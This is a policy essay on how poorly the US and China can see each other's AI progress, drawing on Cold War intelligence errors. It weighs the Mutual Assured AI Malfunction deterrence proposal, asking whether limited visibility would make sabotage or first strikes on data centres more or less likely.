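In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model built with far less computing power than leading American models. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), treats this as a warning about judging a rival's progress by counting its chips. DeepSeek credited better algorithms, which satellite photographs could not have revealed. Senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

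A laboratory can also keep a finished model to itself. Training a large model from scratch takes many chips and a long time, but developers can improve it afterwards with much less additional training. Barnett and Scher warn that a rival might get no advance notice of a dangerous ability if it needed only this additional training.

Some of the chips that Chinese companies use are outside China. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, American rules don't limit how much computing power Chinese customers can rent remotely, even on advanced Nvidia chips. If the cloud companies keep track of the total, they apparently don't share it with the US government. Chinese secrecy did not cause this gap in American knowledge, and Washington could probably narrow it by requiring the companies to identify and report their customers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*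 recommends something similar.

Intentions are even harder to see. A country can use the same chips to train a new model, answer customers' questions or support its army, and Huawei describes the servers at Horinger as suitable for both training and running models. Arnold imagines American analysts seeing China stockpile advanced chips and concluding that it is racing ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud service. Analysts studying Soviet vaccine plants had the same difficulty.

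Testing published Chinese models, as the US government's testing centre CAISI does, partly fills these gaps. In May 2025, Recorded Future (2025) used test scores, user ratings and expert opinion to estimate that Chinese models were three to six months behind American ones. Testing a published model shows the minimum its developer could do at the time of release, but not what the developer has built since or whether it has withheld something better.

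People also still provide some of the missing information. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* describes a ten-day trip on which foreign writers and researchers visited several leading Chinese AI companies, including Moonshot, and learned that a shortage of computing power was holding the companies back. Visitors mostly learn what their hosts are willing to tell them, but an American in 1950 could not have toured a Soviet design bureau at all. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder discussed Huawei's hardware and his own company's computing resources in unusual detail, though such a transcript may contain boasts.

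### Errors in both directions

During the Cold War, American analysts expected the Soviet atomic bomb four years later than it arrived and badly underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme. They also believed in a large Soviet missile force that did not exist. On this precedent, Americans who have a poor view of Chinese AI can be expected to make large errors about it, but they could either overestimate or underestimate China.

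Americans seem to have both underestimated and overestimated Chinese AI within a few months. American officials had underestimated DeepSeek in January 2025. In late April, RAND's commentary *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would probably match American models that year, but a year later CAISI found DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind. The commentary was right that the United States would keep its large advantage in computing power, which analysts could count, whereas they had to guess when Chinese models would catch up.

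When evidence is missing, whether analysts overestimate or underestimate a rival often depends on their assumptions. Geologists' surveys persuaded the CIA that the Soviet Union was short of uranium, while the US Air Force, which wanted more bombers, tended to give higher estimates of the Soviet bomber fleet. Interests can also influence estimates of Chinese AI. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has argued that China already has enough computing power to build the most advanced models. ChinaTalk disputes this, and Nvidia would benefit if American officials believed Huang and relaxed their limits on chip sales.

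Estimates of China's AI progress should be most accurate for individual large data centres and less accurate for the country's total computing power. They should be least accurate for the abilities of unreleased models and the date of the next breakthrough, which a government afraid of falling behind would most want to know.

### Whether watching can keep the peace

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think rivals can see enough of each other's AI projects to prevent either from seizing control. They expect governments to sabotage any rival project that comes close to superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at almost every intellectual task), because a country that had it alone might be able to disarm all the others. If every government expects sabotage, none has much reason to try to get superintelligence alone. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual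 assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed itself.

The threat of sabotage works only if rivals can find the AI project and damage it in time. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that they can, because data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily, most laboratories have weak security, and few suppliers can make the best chips. Rivals could begin with minor sabotage and threaten worse if the project continued. The clearest reason to act would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human help.

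Arnold agrees that rivals have reason to interfere but doubts that they can track each other's progress well enough to do so safely. Chips and data centres may be poor measures of progress, a breakthrough could come too quickly for anyone to react, and the work is spread over many laboratories and sites. He adds that spying on a project could itself provoke a conflict, because the same access lets a rival steal the technology. An intruder who entered a laboratory's network to check its progress could also copy its methods, so assessment and acquisition are harder to separate in AI than they were in the Cold War.

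In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that poor visibility into rivals' progress makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not governments adopt their proposals. This is fair, but they concede much of Arnold's point by accepting that a government without a clear view might attack too early or by mistake. They want countries to agree on inspections to reduce this risk. Their arrangement is therefore more convincing as a reason to build better monitoring than as a description of what would keep the peace today. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* is more critical, and argues that the proposal's limits on AI development are unclear and impossible to monitor.

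*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the United States could not keep a superintelligence project secret from China, because Chinese analysts could watch its energy use, buildings, suppliers and researchers. China would keep pace if it could steal from the project, and might attack it before it was finished if it could not. Gathering the work at one guarded site for security could make an attack easier by creating a single target. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise expect a project in a remote desert to be easy to see by satellite.

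China would probably notice a project of that size, but it might not know how close the project was to success. Likewise, in 1942 Flerov could tell Stalin that the Americans had a secret uranium project, but not when it would produce a bomb.

The Soviet bomb test of 1949 left radioactive dust as evidence. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* doubts that any instrument will give such clear evidence of the first superintelligent system, and expects that even the country where it is developed might take time to recognize it.

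According to Barnett and Scher, rivals must be able to detect and stop a dangerous project before its owner can finish it in secret. Satellites give enough warning of new buildings, because each one at Horinger took about two years from the start of its shell to full operation. They may not give enough warning of a better training method used on chips already in place. Hendrycks and Khoja think an intelligence recursion would probably take months or years, which would leave rivals time to act if they knew it had begun.

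### Who would be tempted to strike first

China can probably see American AI better than the United States can see Chinese AI. Epoch AI publishes the location and estimated capacity of most of the largest American data centres, including Colossus 2 and four others with more than 600,000 H100-equivalents each. American laboratories employ foreigners and have had lax security. The United States can download Chinese models and photograph Chinese data centres, but it has fewer ways to learn what Chinese laboratories have not released.

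A made-up example shows how this inequality might affect the temptation to attack. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rival is close to a decisive breakthrough. A well-informed government gets a warning 90% of the time when the rival is close and 5% of the time when it is not. For a poorly informed government, the figures are 60% and 30%. After a warning, the well-informed government should put the chance that the rival is close at 67%, and the poorly informed one at only 18%. Without a warning, the well-informed government should put it at about 1%, and the poorly informed one at about 6%.

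| Chance of a breakthrough at which leaders would strike | How often a well-informed government strikes | How often a poorly informed government strikes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14% of the time | Never |
| 15% | 14% of the time | 33% of the time |
| 5% | 14% of the time | Always |

Poor visibility prevents strikes when leaders demand strong evidence, because they never become sure enough to order one. But if leaders will act on a small chance that a rival is close to a breakthrough, poor visibility produces far more strikes, most of them mistaken. If a poorly informed government struck whenever it put that chance at 15% or more, about four in five of its strikes would hit a rival that was not close. Arnold fears leaders who would act on such a small chance because they believe that losing the race would be fatal. The Modern War Institute writes that uncertainty about nuclear forces might encourage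 risky behaviour or make leaders more reluctant to strike first.

When American leaders overestimated the Soviet missile force during the Cold War, they flew more spy planes and faced pressure to buy more bombers, but they did not attack. If they overestimated Chinese AI in the same way, they would be more likely to speed up their own programme and spy more aggressively than to bomb a data centre. The record on sabotage is less reassuring. British and American intelligence prepared to contaminate Soviet calcium in 1948, and by Weiss's account the CIA supplied faulty chips in the 1980s. A cyberattack on a data centre would likewise be a much smaller step than a war, so leaders might order one on weaker evidence.

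The danger would also differ between the two countries. China is behind in AI and has more to fear from a sudden American advance. It knows more about its rival's work than the United States does, which should protect it from some false alarms. But if the Americans were close to superintelligence, China would be more likely to know it and would already have a list of targets. The United States has less to fear while it leads, but because it knows less about Chinese laboratories, it is more likely to be alarmed by something harmless. If those laboratories stopped publishing their models, the United States would lose one of its best ways to check.

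A country that hides its work also has trouble proving that it is not a threat, as Gorbachev found with his defence budget. American officials might not believe a Chinese promise to stop short of superintelligence. Barnett and Scher suggest that governments could agree to monitor each other's AI projects, as the Treaty on Open Skies allowed reconnaissance flights. China might refuse, as Khrushchev did when Eisenhower proposed such flights in 1955. If Chinese AI were weaker than Americans feared, inspections would make an American attack less likely, but China would lose the bargaining power it gained from that fear.
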